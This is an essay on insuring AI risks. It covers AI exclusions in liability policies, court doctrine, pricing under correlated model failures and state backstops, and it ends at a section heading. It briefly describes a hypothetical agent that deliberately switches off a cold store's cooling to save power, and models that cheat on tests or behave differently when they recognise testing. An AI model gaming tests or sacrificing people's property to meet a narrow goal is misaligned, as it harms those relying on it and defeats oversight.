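PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) says the AI exclusions clarify that ISO's general liability policies never contemplated AI exposure, but also that attaching one will generally reduce cover. These statements are hard to reconcile, and policyholders will quote the second. Policyholder Pulse argues that if an insurer needed an AI exclusion in 2026, its 2022 or 2023 policy probably covered AI claims. GTE's similar argument failed because its older policies already excluded the loss.

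Older policies may continue to cover AI claims for years, because many general liability policies pay for injury or damage that happens during the policy year, even if the lawsuit comes much later. A business sued in 2028 over an injury in 2025 could claim on its 2025 policy, which probably has no AI exclusion.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a much broader exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' and officers' liability (D&O), and fiduciary liability policies, the last of which cover people who manage employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the exclusion in full. It removes coverage for any claim based on, arising out of or attributable to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity".

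The last few words extend the exclusion to other people's AI. If a fraudster deceives a company's staff with a fake video, and a client sues because nobody spotted it, the exclusion applies even if the company uses no AI itself. The clause also excludes claims over a chatbot's promises, so a company in Air Canada's position could not recover from an errors and omissions policy that contains it. Other parts exclude claims over inadequate AI training, statements to investors about AI, and breaches of AI regulations.

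Berkley also defines AI far more broadly than ISO defines generative AI. Its definition closely follows the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A bank's credit-scoring model would qualify, as would many tools that businesses used long before ChatGPT. A definition this broad can remove a great deal of cover when an insurer uses it in an exclusion.

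### Filed, approved and in force

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators before using it. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool", which the insurer may attach to every policy, only to those of risky customers, or to none. In some states an insurer can use a form if the regulator does not reject it within a set time.

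Published figures for AI exclusions measure different stages of this process. The 41% approval rate comes from Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings, and the counts of records come from the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, as reported by Rosanes (2026) in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

| Figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
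| More than 60 | Insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 | CSIS |
| Over 80% | Requests from large insurers' subsidiaries that regulators had approved by April | CSIS |
| Over 41% | Approval rate for generative AI exclusions early in 2026; regulators rejected under 1% | Big "I" |
| 4,078 | State-level filing records up to 31 July | Rosanes |
| 2,369 | Records already in force, 58% of the total | Rosanes |

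The two approval rates are hard to reconcile. Leaving undecided filings out of Insuraviews' count would raise its approval rate to about 98%, so pending cases alone probably do not explain the gap. The two counts may cover different insurers. By either count, regulators have seldom refused a filing. When they did, their reasons included excessive breadth, missing definitions, and conflicts with new state laws on AI.

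None of these figures is a count of policies. An insurer that files one form in 30 states could create 30 records before it attaches the form to any policy. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) bases its headline on the same 2,369 records. The headline may well be true, but the records do not establish it. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

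Insuraviews found that seven insurers had made over 60% of the generative AI filings, and that Liberty Mutual and AXA alone had made almost 28%. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of the ordinary policy. A business's ordinary policy could therefore cover an AI accident that its umbrella or excess policy excludes.

Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that she expected some version of an AI exclusion to reach most kinds of policy quickly, but said broad exclusions could make an insurer less attractive to customers. Insuraviews' presenters expect some insurers to exclude AI altogether and others to restore cover for uses that the customer discloses and an outsider can audit.

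### The British turn to affirmative wording

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some British insurers were replacing implied AI cover with affirmative cover, which names the risk and the terms on which they insure it, while American insurers remained focused on exclusions. CFC, a specialist insurer based in London, had added express AI cover to seven product lines in June, according to CSIS.

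Lloyd's rule on silent cyber may partly explain the difference, because underwriters can comply with it by either covering the risk or excluding it.

A policy that expressly covers AI can give a customer less cover than one that does not mention it. Fenwick warns that an endorsement listing particular AI risks may limit cover to those risks. If a policy names wrong answers and data leaks, for example, the insurer may argue that it does not cover a warehouse of food spoiled by an AI failure.

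### How far "arising out of" reaches

In July 2026 McMullin said there was still no leading case on how courts would interpret AI exclusions. Judges will probably start with older disputes over the phrase "arising out of", which they have interpreted in different ways.

New York courts read the phrase broadly. In *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing* (1996), a woman assaulted in an apartment building sued the owner for poor security. The policy excluded claims based on assault, and the owner argued that this one was based on negligence. The New York Court of Appeals applied the exclusion because there would have been no claim but for the assault. It saw no significant difference between "based on" and "arising out of".

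California's highest court has ruled more favourably for policyholders. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man filed down the trigger of his pistol to make it fire more easily, then drove off the road to chase rabbits with the gun in his hand. The car hit a bump, the gun went off, and the shot paralysed a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a car. The court made the insurer pay anyway, because filing the trigger was a separate act of negligence that the policy covered.

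Suppose a technician had disconnected the cold store's temperature alarm a week before the agent switched off the cooling. A New York court would probably still apply the CG 40 47 exclusion, because the food would not have spoiled but for the agent. In California, the maintenance firm could argue that disconnecting the alarm was independent negligence, like filing the trigger. The insurer would reply that disconnecting an alarm cannot spoil food by itself, although the same was true of the modified trigger, which had not hurt anyone by itself.

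The phrase matters most to businesses that use AI for a small part of their work. In Rosanes's example, a contractor that uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job could face the exclusion if that estimate contributes to a later claim. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, also warns that the wording may apply when AI is only one contributing factor. Policyholder Pulse, however, notes that courts have found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. On that reasoning, the contractor should easily get cover if a visitor trips over a toolbox on the site, but would have difficulty if a beam collapses because AI miscalculated it.

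### Which systems are generative

The cold store's agent is clearly generative under ISO's definition if it runs on a large language model, because the definition requires only the ability to create content or responses. It would not matter that the harm came from a command to a cooling unit rather than from text.

A system trained only to choose a fan speed is harder to classify. An insurer could argue that the exclusion applies because the system learned from data and each setting is a "response" to a temperature reading. The policyholder could answer that the exclusion is for *generative* AI, that the examples it lists are all media or code, and that an ordinary buyer would not call a fan speed generated content. Big "I" draws a similar line between systems that process data to make decisions and those that create something new. The policyholder seems to have the better argument, especially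 because courts read exclusions narrowly.

The same reading would leave out the factory camera in Lyons's example, which marks each product "pass" or "fail" and so generates very little. Yet the camera illustrates the repeated losses that insurers want to avoid. Berkley's definition, which includes systems that produce predictions or decisions, would cover it.

Insurers have also begun mentioning autonomous agents explicitly in their definitions, according to Big "I". Such definitions would settle many disputes over agents but start others over what makes a system autonomous.

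### Lessons from pollution and Covid-19

Insurers have written broad exclusions before. In the mid-1980s, American general liability policies began to exclude injury from "pollutants", commonly defined as any irritant or contaminant, including chemicals and fumes. Read literally, that definition covers many ordinary accidents.

State courts disagreed about whether to read the pollution exclusion literally. In *MacKinnon v. Truck Insurance Exchange* (2003), a landlord had hired a company to spray for wasps, and a tenant died, allegedly from the pesticide. The California Supreme Court limited the exclusion to what people commonly think of as environmental pollution, so the exclusion did not apply. In *Deni Associates v. State Farm* (1998), someone knocked over a blueprint machine and spilled ammonia in an office building. The Florida Supreme Court applied the exclusion as written, and the insurer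 won.

Courts were still deciding the limits of the pollution exclusion 40 years after insurers adopted it. In April 2025, the Illinois Supreme Court agreed to consider whether such an exclusion applies to emissions that a government permit allowed, according to Policyholder Pulse.

When insurers introduced a pollution exclusion around 1970, they described it to state regulators as a clarification. In *Morton International v. General Accident* (1993), the New Jersey Supreme Court concluded that they had concealed a large reduction in cover and refused to give the exclusion its full effect. An insurer that described its AI exclusion to a regulator as a clarification could face the same argument. Openly calling it a reduction in cover should be safer.

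Insurers had much more success excluding viruses. After the SARS outbreak, ISO wrote a property insurance exclusion in 2006 for loss caused by any virus or bacterium that can make people ill. Most courts that considered it in Covid-19 cases enforced it. In *Mudpie v. Travelers* (2021), a San Francisco children's shop argued that government closure orders, not the virus, had caused its losses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed because the virus was the reason for the orders. The shop would have lost anyway because it had suffered no physical loss of property.

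CG 40 47 resembles both exclusions in part. Its definition can be read nearly as broadly as that of a pollutant, which should help the contractor with one AI estimate. But an agent that damages a customer's goods while running equipment by itself is close to the main risk insurers meant to exclude, as Covid-19 was for the virus exclusion. *Mudpie* also suggests that the exclusion can sometimes apply even when a human decision comes between the AI and the loss. An insurer could argue that a technician who switched off the cooling on an AI system's advice was like the officials who closed the shops because of the virus.

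Policyholders can also argue that an exclusion must not "swallow" the insurance. According to Policyholder Pulse, this argument will be strongest for companies whose whole business depends on AI. It may still fail, because a general liability policy with CG 40 47 still pays when a visitor slips in the lobby. A court might find that the policy was a poor bargain but still provided some coverage.

### Who has to prove what

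McGuireWoods' *Insurance Claims Deserve Better Than an Algorithm's Opinion* (2026) restates the usual rule that an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. To rely on CG 40 47, an insurer must therefore prove both that the system was generative and that the harm arose out of it.

Poor records will therefore hurt the insurer more often than the policyholder. If nobody can tell whether the agent or a faulty relay switched off the cooling, a business with a general liability policy needs to show only that an accident caused damage the policy covers. Its insurer must connect that accident to AI to rely on the exclusion. Insurers that attach the exclusion have good reason to require customers to keep logs.

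The insurer may have to pay for lawyers long before anyone settles these questions. In general, if any claim in a lawsuit is potentially covered, the insurer has to defend the whole suit. If a customer sues over "negligent control of the cooling system" without mentioning AI, the firm's insurer could have to pay for the defence while the parties investigate what happened.

### When an agent acts on purpose

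Even without an AI exclusion, the insurer can argue that there was no accident. The cold store's agent switched off the cooling intentionally, insofar as software can have intentions, and the firm had deliberately put it in charge. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists whether an AI failure counts as an accident among the questions that courts will probably have to decide.

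A dispute between Meta and its liability insurers shows how this argument could work. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. They include about 3,400 complaints on behalf of individual children, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and claims by 43 states, according to the Delaware Superior Court's *Corrected Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The insurers asked the court to declare that they did not have to defend Meta.

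In February 2026 Judge Sheldon Rennie ruled for the insurers under California law. Carlton Fields' *No Accident, No Duty to Defend* sets out the two questions he considered:

- Did the lawsuits allege anything other than deliberate conduct?
- If not, did they allege an "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" that might have caused the harm?

He answered no to both. Whether Meta meant to hurt anyone was irrelevant, because the lawsuits alleged that Meta had chosen its features to keep young people on its platforms and that those features had done so.

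A month later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent in one of the underlying cases. Meta argued that this showed its conduct could have been accidental. Rennie rejected this argument in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), explaining that under California law a company can be negligent even if there was no insured accident. Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026).

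Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026) describes the ruling as narrow. It argues that most courts treat the unexpected and unintended result of a deliberate act as an accident, and that there is no clear reason to treat software design differently from other product design. The objection is a good one, because every manufacturer chooses its designs deliberately. If that were enough to rule out an accident, liability insurance would cover few defective products.

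Even under Rennie's test, the maintenance firm has a fair case. Meta's features allegedly worked as Meta had planned, so the complaints against it lacked an unexpected happening. The maintenance firm wanted both lower power bills and cold food, so it was arguably unexpected that the agent sacrificed the food. The insurer would answer that this happening was not independent, because the firm had asked the agent to save power.

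The AI agent's own purpose should not count against the firm, because ISO's policy excludes damage expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured, and the agent is not an insured. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that an employer's careless hiring and supervision could be an accident even though the employee had deliberately abused a child. By the same reasoning, an agent's bad decision can be an accident from the firm's point of view.

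Developers are more exposed to the reasoning in the Meta case, because claimants will often attack their design choices. A lawsuit based only on Abungu's point that developers chose to build opaque systems might persuade a jury but also give the developer's insurer a reason not to pay. Claimants who want the insurance money would do better to allege careless testing as well. Developers have more protection in New York, where the court in the Johnstown landfill case ruled that taking a calculated risk did not amount to intending the damage.

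### The cold store's insurance, with and without CG 40 47

Suppose the maintenance firm owes its customer the full $2 million, and the developer contributes its maximum of $60,000. The firm has two layers of liability insurance, each covering $1 million. The agent runs on a large language model, the court treats the agent's mistake as an accident, and no other exclusion applies.

| AI exclusion in the firm's policies | Insurers bear | Developer bears | Firm bears |
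|---|---|---|---|
| None, or CG 40 48 only | $1,940,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| In the upper layer only | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | $940,000 |
| CG 40 47 in the first layer, and a matching exclusion above it | $0 | $60,000 | $1,940,000 |

One endorsement can therefore cost the firm more than 32 times what it pays the developer in a year. The firm would probably have to pay its own lawyers too. If the court allowed only the $400,000 for the food, the firm would pay $340,000 with CG 40 47 in its first layer and nothing without it. If the agent were a simple controller that a court did not consider generative, the first row would apply whichever ISO form the policy had.

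The lost sales are in the first row because general liability insurance pays damages "because of" property damage. Most courts read that phrase to include the financial consequences of the damage, according to Barnes & Thornburg. If a court took the minority view, the insured firm would have to pay most of the $1.6 million itself.

The assumption that no other exclusion applies is generous to the firm. The insurer could argue that the food was in the firm's care, custody or control, or that running the cooling was a professional service. The firm could reasonably respond to the first argument that it controlled the machinery and never handled the food.

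An errors and omissions policy might not cover the losses excluded by CG 40 47. Such policies often exclude property damage, and the insurer could argue that the claims for the food and the lost sales both arise from that damage. If the policy also had Berkley's exclusion, the firm would lose any remaining coverage. CG 40 47 does not affect the customer's own property insurance, but that insurance may not pay either.

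### Whether an exclusion shows that the risk was foreseeable

After an AI accident, a developer or deployer may argue that nobody could have expected it. The other side could point to the insurance exclusions. ISO had published wording to exclude injury and property damage from generative AI in July 2025, dozens of insurers had filed to use it, and the defendant's own renewal papers may have included it. A company that received those papers would have trouble claiming that it had never considered the risk.

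This argument is an inference from law on other subjects. The closest support may be *Kel Kim*, where the tenant could have anticipated trouble finding insurance, and the UCC's comments on events a party had been warned about.

The defendant's best reply is that insurers exclude risks they cannot price, which is different from expecting a particular loss. Lam told Insurance Journal that exclusions give underwriters enough stability to accept customers they might otherwise turn away, and said AI creates exposures "that were never contemplated before". Insurers also exclude war from policies in peaceful countries, which does not mean they expect a war there.

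The reply is convincing about specific accidents. CG 40 47 is too general to warn anyone that an agent might let food spoil to save power, so it does little for a claimant if the court examines the exact chain of events. It helps more if the court accepts a broad description, such as property damage by an AI agent, because the exclusion refers to almost exactly that.

Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 411, a claimant cannot use the fact that someone did or did not have liability insurance to prove negligence. A judge might well apply the rule to an AI exclusion in the defendant's own policy if the claimant offers it for the same purpose. The rule is less likely to stop a claimant from citing ISO's published form as evidence of what the industry knew, and it should matter less in a contract dispute about what the parties expected when they signed.

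The date of the contract matters in that kind of dispute. If the maintenance firm signed with the cold store in 2024, an exclusion published a year later is not evidence of what either of them foresaw. But if the firm signed a month after its insurer added CG 40 47, the cold store could reasonably ask why the firm accepted the work without a clause about AI failures.

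## How insurers price AI risk and how much they will cover

An insurer that decides not to exclude AI bases its price on the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its average size. If a policyholder has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The insurer adds its expenses, such as salaries and brokers' commissions, and a profit. It also charges for uncertainty, because some years will be much worse than average and it needs enough capital to survive them. For AI, the charge for uncertainty is the hardest to set and can be much larger than the expected loss.

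### A thousand policyholders and one model

Suppose an insurer sells this policy to 1,000 businesses, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If one business's accident makes no other accident more likely, the actual total will usually be fairly close to that. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is about $3.1 million:

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million

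Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and every loss comes from a fault that hits all of them at once. Each business still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year on average. But in 99 years out of 100 it pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $1 billion.

Insurance regulators commonly require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a loss expected only once in 200 years. The table shows how this would affect the price if investors want a 10% yearly return on the capital and expenses are $3,000 per policy. In the middle column, equal numbers of businesses use each of three AI models, which fail independently.

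| | Independent losses | Three models | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly total | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| One-in-200-year total | $19 million | $333 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond the average | $9 million | $323 million | $990 million |
| Cost of that capital, per policy | $900 | $32,300 | $99,000 |
| Premium, with expected loss and expenses | $13,900 | $45,300 | $112,000 |

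Few businesses would pay $112,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. With three models instead of one, a disastrous year is about three times as likely but costs a third as much, so the insurer needs far less capital.

The real market resembles the middle column in some ways. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for the models that businesses build on. The paper's 37 authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist AI insurance business. Many of the 37 would benefit from a bigger market for AI insurance, although not every author endorses every claim.

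Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but much less when the model keeps running and makes the same bad decision everywhere, because nobody knows to switch.

For now, insurers control accumulation risk mainly by keeping coverage limits low and excluding large failures at model providers. Such an exclusion moves the insurer towards the left-hand column but would leave the cold store's maintenance firm uninsured for a provider-wide outage. The exclusion can also be hard to apply without good logs of what the agent did.

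### Nine criteria for an insurable risk

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

| Criterion | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Losses happen at random | Hard to judge when nobody has systematically tested the system |
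| Maximum possible loss is bearable | Faulty code could disrupt services across the economy |
| Average loss is moderate | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be expensive |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Too little data today, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Insurer and customer have similar information | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage their systems |
| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
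| Limits are acceptable to customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Systems can produce harmful or biased content |
| Cover is legally permissible | The law on copyright, liability and AI is still changing |

Jia and colleagues highlight three failures: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what insurers and customers know. CSIS cites the same assessment but lists loss frequency instead of the average loss. The original list is more consistent with Jia and colleagues' view that losses will soon be frequent enough to study.

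They describe their ratings as subjective, and their rating for the average loss seems the weakest. They give examples of AI incidents that could be very expensive, but these are weak evidence of the average loss because some incidents cost little. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, cost the airline C$812.02.

CSIS considers the information gap the most fundamental failure because closing it would make every other failure easier to fix. That is probably right for premiums and loss frequency, but less so for the maximum possible loss. In the example above, the insurer could know everything about each of its 1,000 customers and still owe $1 billion in a bad year.

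### What buyers want and what underwriters believe

In February 2025, the same Geneva Association study surveyed 600 people who make or influence business insurance decisions, 100 in each of the six largest insurance markets. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution.

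The survey's results warrant caution because it included only businesses that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years, and because respondents didn't have to spend any money. Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms said they would pay the extra 10%.

In a survey taken five months before ISO published its exclusions, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed that their existing policies covered generative AI. Many may have been right at the time, but the exclusions could since have removed that cover for some of them.

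Demand for coverage was strongest among businesses that used generative AI most often or had already suffered a severe failure. Insurers worry about this pattern, called adverse selection, in which those who know they are riskiest buy the most insurance. If an insurer charges everyone the same price, careful firms find it too expensive and leave, which makes the average customer riskier.

Underwriters, who decide which customers to insure and at what price, may not know which ones are careful. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants about AI losses. Trout and colleagues report that 94% were underwriters and that nearly half of respondents thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. They contrast this with a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

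The contrast is weaker than it looks because different people answered different questions in the two surveys, and a firm that uses AI only to summarise meetings may manage that risk adequately without any plan for autonomous agents. More worryingly, according to the same paper, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026 was silent cover, which they have not priced.

### Why past claims go out of date

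Insurers usually estimate the chance of a loss from past claims. This works well for motor insurance because cars and drivers change little from one year to the next. AI agents change faster. Trout and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that the length of tasks agents can complete without human help doubles about every four months, which would be a 64-fold increase over two years. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the systems that caused the claims may be out of use.

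Insurers can use claims data to estimate both how often losses occur and how much they cost, and the cost estimates should stay valid longer. If a chatbot copies protected text or leaks customer records, the legal bill should be similar to what it would be if an employee had done the same. Insurers have decades of data on the employee cases, but they lack a reliable estimate of how often a particular AI agent will do either.

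Insurers have priced risks with little data before. Early insurers of nuclear power estimated about one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which later turned out to be roughly right. A US government report from the same period estimated one in every 20,000 years. This precedent is only partly encouraging for AI, because engineers could inspect a reactor that would change little over decades, while an AI agent may change several times during a one-year policy.

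### Whether AI incidents are becoming rarer

Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four measures: entries in a public database of AI incidents, lawsuits, and the moderation and safety figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Their usage index combines users, messages and tokens (the small units of text that models process) with business spending on model access, which counts double. Both indices start at 1 in 2023.

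By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. This ratio also fell clearly in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two measures.

But the index covers only three years, and it mixes actual harm with harm that companies prevented, for example by banning an account. Most of the usage data come from consumers, while insurers mainly need to know about businesses. The token count also overstates the growth in use, because newer models use many more tokens to reason through problems. The ratio of OpenAI's moderation figures to the number of ChatGPT messages fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025.

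Even if the 80% fall is accurate, it does not justify lower premiums for each customer. A business whose use of AI grew in line with the index would still have almost four times as many incidents as in 2023. An insurer that set its premium by revenue or number of employees could miss this increase, so the authors want premiums to reflect how much a customer uses AI.

The index also doesn't measure the size of losses, which may be growing. The paper contrasts Air Canada's refund with later lawsuits over deaths and with a Minnesota solar company's claim that false statements by Google's AI search cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

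### Pricing on test results

Since past claims are a poor guide, Trout and colleagues propose testing each customer's system and using the results to set the premium. They suggest this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, and exposure is how much the customer uses AI. To estimate the probability of an incident, testers give the agent realistic tasks and count its failures. They also attack the system to find out how bad a failure could be. The next three factors adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards, the customer's industry, and the risk that many customers will have losses at the same time.

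Suppose an agent performs 5,000 tasks a year and causes harm in one out of 10,000, at an average cost of $30,000. The expected loss is $15,000 a year. The insurer might multiply this by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.2 for a risky industry and 1.5 for accumulation. With a 10% profit margin, the premium would be $27,000. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so a real insurer would charge more. The accumulation factor could also be much higher, and would have to be about 11 in the earlier example with a single shared model.

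The probability is the least reliable part of this estimate because serious failures are rare. If the agent completes 1,000 test tasks without causing harm, a standard statistical rule lets the insurer be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about three in 1,000. At that rate, the expected loss would be $450,000, 30 times the figure above. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harm-free tests, as in the earlier product liability example, and the testers might have to start again after a major update.

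Testing helps insurers identify unreliable AI systems more than it helps them price reliable ones. If an agent fails 2% of its tasks, a few hundred tests will show this, and an insurer can refuse to cover it. If two agents pass every test, the insurer has little basis for charging more to cover one than the other, unless their safeguards differ or one could do more damage.

### Cheating rates as a rating factor

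A cheaper approach would be to test each model once and use the result for every customer that relies on it. A rating factor is a characteristic that changes the premium, such as a driver's age.

If one AI model cheated in 1% of test runs and another cheated in 60% on the same tasks, the second would not necessarily be 60 times as expensive to insure. Cheating on a test costs nobody any money, and the damage a cheating agent could do at work depends on what it can control and who checks it. A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Trout and colleagues consider standard benchmarks useful for an initial sorting of risks but less useful for pricing a particular system. It seems right to treat cheating rates the same way until insurers can compare them with claims. An underwriter could reasonably ask more questions of a firm whose model cheats in half its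 runs.

Using such a factor widely could also increase accumulation risk. If insurers gave a large discount for the model with the lowest cheating rate, many customers would switch to it. Each might have fewer losses, but more of them would depend on the same model, and the insurer's exposure would be closer to the right-hand column of the first table. The discount would need to account for both effects.

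### The AI insurance on sale

Some insurers already sell policies that expressly cover AI. These policies differ mainly in what triggers payment. The table draws on descriptions by Jia and colleagues.

| Seller | What triggers payment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A financial loss from an AI failure; nobody has to sue | Experts examine the system first; its error rate affects the price |
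| Armilla | Liability or legal costs because a model underperformed, for example through errors or false statements | Lloyd's syndicates run by Chaucer and Axis Capital back the policy; it also covers regulatory violations |
| AXA XL | Contaminated training data, use of data without permission, or breach of the EU's AI Act | An addition to a cyber policy, mainly for companies that develop their own models |
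| PICC, in China | A formal claim that generated content infringed copyright, portrait rights or reputation | Someone must first make the claim during the policy period |

Munich Re's approach avoids some disputes over negligence and foreseeability, because the customer does not have to show that it owes anyone damages. CSIS describes a case in which Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. The approach works best when failures are easy to count, such as wrong decisions on loan applications. It would be harder to agree on an error rate for an agent that does many different jobs.

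PICC's policy would probably not help the cold store, because nobody there complained about generated content. AXA XL's probably wouldn't either, because the maintenance firm bought its agent from another company. A policy like Armilla's looks more suitable, provided it treats switching off the cooling as underperformance.

AIUC has published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. To be certified, a company's agent must reach set scores in quarterly tests, and AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. Trout and colleagues compare it favourably with some broader standards on technical detail, but acknowledge that it is more burdensome and disclose that three of them work for AIUC. CFC has added AI cover to its existing products. Testudo, another specialist, compiles data on lawsuits over generative AI. According to CSIS, Testudo put the yearly growth in these lawsuits at 137% in 2024–25.

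Specialist AI policies cover at most about $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is enough for the cold store's $2 million loss but far too little for a large company whose agents deal with millions of people. Trout and colleagues believe large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. They also say current policies are expensive, hard to get and often narrow.

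Cyber insurance is a less optimistic comparison. After about three decades, it covers only 28% of an insured business's loss in an average breach. Insurers also pass about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, which suggests that they are still uncomfortable holding the risk themselves.

### How much cover the AI labs have

The companies that build the leading models are especially hard to insure. There are too few of them for an insurer to offset one company's large losses with premiums from many others, and a fault in one model could lead to claims from customers around the world.

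CSIS reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of insurance cover. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and is paying from its own funds. Even if OpenAI's policy covered copyright claims, its reported cover would pay for only about a fifth of a settlement that size. CSIS also reports that Anthropic has considered using investors' money for future settlements.

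The labs' standard contracts limit what a business customer can recover to about a year's fees, so more insurance for the labs would not help much with an ordinary contract claim. It would matter more to injured people who have no contract with the lab, and to customers whose claims fall outside the cap.

### When the state shares the loss

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to struggle but cope with AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Above roughly $50 billion, they think governments would have to provide most of the money. Existing schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism offer two models.

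The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without a limit on their liability. Ordinary insurers now cover about the first $500 million of an accident. All reactor operators share the next layer, about $13 billion, which they pay after an accident. For a commercial reactor, the law caps the industry's liability at these two layers and leaves Congress to decide what further compensation to provide, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering the third layer.

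Terrorism insurance schemes began after insurers withdrew. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after an IRA bombing in the City of London. Insurers pay premiums into a shared fund, and the Treasury guarantees any claims the fund cannot meet. In the United States, terrorism exclusions spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some borrowers could no longer meet the insurance terms of their bank loans, which held up large construction projects.

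Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002. Under its current terms, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover. After a large attack, each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of policy, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay the other $400 million. The government charges nothing in advance but can later recover some of what it pays through surcharges on policies.

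CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered AI scheme like Price-Anderson, to be introduced in stages, though elsewhere it compares the idea to TRIA. TRIA spreads the cost among insurers, their customers and taxpayers, which makes sense when the attackers are outsiders who will never pay, whereas Price-Anderson makes the industry that created the danger pay first. Price-Anderson seems the fairer precedent if an AI company's own model caused the disaster.

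The nuclear scheme would be hard to copy exactly. Its $13 billion layer works out at about $140 million for each of America's roughly 95 reactors. If five AI labs shared the same amount, each would owe $2.6 billion, nearly nine times OpenAI's reported cover. Trout and colleagues suggest that the labs form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and sell some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, so they are unlikely to supply most of the money soon.

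Any AI scheme would also need a way to decide which disasters qualify. A nuclear accident happens at a known plant, and under TRIA the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism. If an AI agent, a human operator and an attacker all contributed to a power grid failure, someone would have to decide whether it counted as an AI disaster. Insurers would want to know who makes that decision, and by what test, before relying on the government's promise to pay.

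## Whether insurance pushes AI companies towards testing and alignment

An insured company has less reason to prevent accidents because its insurer will pay for them, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer gains a reason to prevent them, and it may know more about prevention than the company does. Scholars have argued for years over which effect is usually stronger, and have recently extended the debate to AI.

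### The debate over insurers as regulators

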